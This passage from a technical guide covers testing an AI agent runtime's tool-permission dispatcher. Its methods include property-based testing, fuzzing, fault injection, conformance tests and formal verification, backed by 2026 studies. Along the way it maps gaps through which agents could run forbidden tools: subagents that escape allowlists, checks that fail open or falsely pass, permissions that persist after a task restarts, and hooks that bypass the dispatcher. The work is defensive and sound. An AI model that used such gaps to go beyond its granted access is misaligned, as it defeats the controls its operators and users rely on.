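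A runtime that refused everything would pass all 18 tests, so the suite also needs requests that should succeed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a good rule for auditing destructive actions: the enforcement layer must deny the ordinary identity, the authorised identity must be able to complete the same action, and neighbouring destructive actions must stay unavailable. In this suite, `read-page` must run throughout, and `export-table` must run once the agent has loaded it and the employee has approved the call.

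The subagent row shows why each route should be tested in all three states. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, subagents in OpenCode inherit only the parent's deny rules. A deny rule for `pay-invoice` would still apply in the subagent. But if `coupon-finder` is blocked only because it isn't on the parent's allowlist, the subagent might be able to run it.

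The developer should repeat each case with malformed requests, such as ones with a missing argument or an unfinished name. Five malformed versions of each case bring the suite to 108 tests. The developer should also delete the status check from a copy of the dispatcher and rerun the suite. If the tests still pass, something else is stopping the requests, or the tests aren't reaching the dispatcher.

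### Generated requests

A developer writes the 18 cases by hand, so they cover only situations the developer thought of. In property-based testing, the developer instead states a rule that must always hold, and a program generates inputs to try to break it. For skills, the rule is that a script may start only if its skill is in (R ∩ L ∩ A) \ (D ∪ N), the set expression from earlier.

For a single skill at a single moment, the developer doesn't need random inputs. Five sets give 2^5 = 32 combinations of membership, and the rule permits exactly one of them, so a test can try them all. Random generation is more useful for sequences of events:

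```
repeat 10,000 times:
    generate a random sequence of events:
        approve, load, unload, disable, re-enable, request, answer prompt
    for each event:
        send it to the runtime
        update a separate, simple record of the five sets
        if a script started:
            check that the record permits its skill
```

If the runtime doesn't recheck a skill's status after the employee approves a call, the generator might need a sequence of 40 events to find the fault. Most property-based testing tools then remove the events that aren't needed to reproduce it, leaving the developer with something like "load `export-table`, request it, disable it, approve the prompt", which is short enough to diagnose.

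Fuzzing, a closely related method, generates large numbers of inputs, often by altering valid ones, and looks for crashes or other bad outcomes. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) explains why agent frameworks are difficult to fuzz. Strict schemas reject most random inputs before they reach the code worth testing, and many bugs produce a wrong result without a crash, so the fuzzer can't easily detect them. The paper's fuzzer uses the framework's specification to generate inputs. It found 40 previously unknown bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. The existing tools used for comparison reported none.

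A dispatcher is easier to fuzz because the set rule already defines what counts as a wrong result. The fuzzer can get past the schemas by starting from valid requests and changing one part at a time.

A test also needs the right rule for deciding what counts as a failure. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a scanner that sends malformed protocol messages to MCP servers on the internet. It reports a problem when a server returns internal details, such as file paths, instead of a standard error. That is a reasonable test of error handling, but a server could run the forbidden tool, return a standard error and still pass.

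Fuzzing may still fail to detect a missing check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a comparison on 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule it should follow. Model-assisted fuzzing found none when the model had to infer the rule from the code, and one when the researchers supplied the rule. Code review by an agent found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. The bugs were in a database and several compression and image libraries, whose inputs are much more complicated than a tool request, so fuzzing would probably do better on a dispatcher. Still, a developer who has written down the set rule should also give it to a model with the runtime's source code and ask the model to look for violations.

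### Making the checks fail

Fault injection tests whether the runtime fails closed. The developer makes a check time out, crash, return unreadable output or return "permit" after the time limit, then sees whether the dispatcher still runs the skill.

The test should use a request that would normally succeed, such as one for `export-table` when it is loaded and approved. If the policy service crashes during that request, the broken policy check is the only reason to refuse, so the request will run if the dispatcher fails open. With `pay-invoice`, the dispatcher may refuse because the separate status check still works, and the test would then pass even if the policy check fails open.

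*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) uses a design worth copying for testing crashes during an action. The researchers fixed the model's proposed actions before injecting any faults, so changes in the model's behaviour couldn't explain the differences between trials. They then measured the effects in the target database.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested five agent systems by intercepting calls to tools, models, safety checks and other agents, and injecting faults. One fault made a safety check record a pass for a request that violated the policy. A dispatcher can't fail closed in this case, because the answer it receives is well-formed but wrong. The useful test is whether another layer limits the damage, such as an agent account on the supplier portal that can't make payments.

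Other fault-injection studies measure how well the model copes with faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) injected twelve kinds of fault into tool responses and tested five agent configurations, which passed 93 of 120 tests on average. The agents handled failed tools much better than bad data. These results help a developer choose a model, but they don't show whether a runtime would permit a call when its own check fails.

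### Comparing the documentation with the product

A conformance test takes one statement from a specification or manual and checks that the software follows it. If the manual says disabling a skill blocks every call to it, the test disables a skill and then tries to call it. The developer should run these tests at every release, since a harmless-looking update can remove a check or change a default.

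An official test suite may leave many requirements unchecked. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the official Python and TypeScript MCP libraries, which many tool servers use to read and validate messages. Both libraries passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite, but the researchers confirmed 32 places where a library didn't enforce the specification, 13 in Python and 19 in TypeScript.

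The official suite mostly sends valid messages to a running server and checks the replies, so it rarely tests whether the server rejects invalid ones. A test client built on the same library may also block an invalid message before it reaches the server. Sun and colleagues avoided this with a client that writes raw messages. The stand-in for the model should also write raw messages instead of building its requests with the runtime's own library.

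Most of the 32 gaps concern the format of values, particularly web addresses, and don't let anyone run a forbidden tool. But they also appear in real services. All 32 public servers the researchers probed accepted two malformed addresses during the opening exchange. When the researchers put a malformed identifier in a request for data, 15 of the 21 servers that supported such requests rejected it.

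Running the code also prevents false alarms. A language model that compared the written rules with the libraries' code flagged 39 possible missing checks, but a closer review, with live tests where possible, ruled out all but five. In one of the cases ruled out, the function did lack the check, but an outer layer rejected the request anyway. The dispute over hurui200320's report on CleverActors was about a similar possibility. In the report, hurui200320 asks for the same check in each of the three places where the code dispatches tools, and for a test that requests an undeclared tool, which would help settle the dispute.

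Tests of finished products can also catch misleading messages. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), researchers tried commercial agents under each available setting, then revoked permissions and repeated the tasks. Claude Cowork's warning led users to expect that permission to delete files would end when they began a new task, but when the researchers restarted the old task, it still had the permission.

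Settings also need testing in combination. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that an Anthropic review of 25 open-source projects found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted but the documentation didn't explain. In OpenSSH, a program for remote access, an experimental signature algorithm was off by default, but people who hadn't logged in could still reach its code because the server ran that code before checking whether its configuration permitted the algorithm. OpenSSH has since fixed this. A disabled skill could have the same problem, so the developer should run the 18 cases under each permission mode and with each important setting switched on and off.

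### Outside the matrix

An agent can score perfectly on the matrix and still be unsafe to use. It could pay a supplier by clicking the portal's payment button, or use `export-table` to put the wrong receipts in a claim. In both cases the dispatcher correctly permits the tool, and only tests of the browser rules, the sandbox or the approval step could reveal the problem.

The matrix also omits some routes, including hooks, plugins and tools that a web page offers. To find others, the developer can search the source code for every place that starts a process or calls a tool, and make the build fail if a new one appears outside the dispatcher. During testing, the operating system can record every process that starts. If a process has no matching entry in the dispatcher's log, the route that started it belongs in the matrix.

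### Proving the dispatcher correct

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input, instead of testing a sample, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. It used to be far too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

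The project began with existing fuzz tests and turned their expected outcomes into properties to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for each entry point and any input under 64 MB, the proofs establish that the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors, and they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof covering a complete program on the much more common x86 processors.

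An assertion can express a permission rule. For example, a dispatcher could assert "this skill is in the runnable set" immediately before it starts a script. A proof that the assertion never fails would cover every input within the stated limits. The dispatcher's decision code may be only a few dozen lines, so proving it correct now looks practical.

Several research systems have a verified core. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) puts the permission decision in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. The compiled Lean code checks each call before Python runs the tool. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also uses Lean. On τ²-bench, agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbade without it and none with it. *Tether* (2026) applies proofs to the policy itself. A language model tries either to prove that no sequence of actions of any length can break a chosen rule or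 to find one that does.

The developer still has to choose the right properties to prove. A dispatcher that refuses every call satisfies "no disabled skill runs", so the developer also needs to prove that permitted calls succeed. Shivakumar and colleagues treat blocking forbidden calls and allowing permitted ones as separate properties. In their example, raising an email limit from one to two kept every legitimate workflow working but allowed a second email that should have been blocked for that task.

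A proof may also describe something other than the program that runs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Claude translated Anthropic's Agent SDK into Lean, which led to 16 proposed fixes. This is a good way to find bugs, but the proofs concern Claude's translation, which might omit an error path in the original. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the translation and the original on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This can catch mistakes in the translation but doesn't prove that the two always agree. Agenra avoids much of the problem because the verified Lean code also makes the decision.

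Even in Agenra, the proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies, the connection between the decision and the tool, or the Lean compiler. They also assume that the runtime handles one call at a time. If an administrator disables `export-table` just as the employee approves it, that assumption may not hold. A developer should build the matrix first and prove the dispatcher correct later, because a proof about the dispatcher can't reveal a hook that starts scripts without calling the dispatcher.
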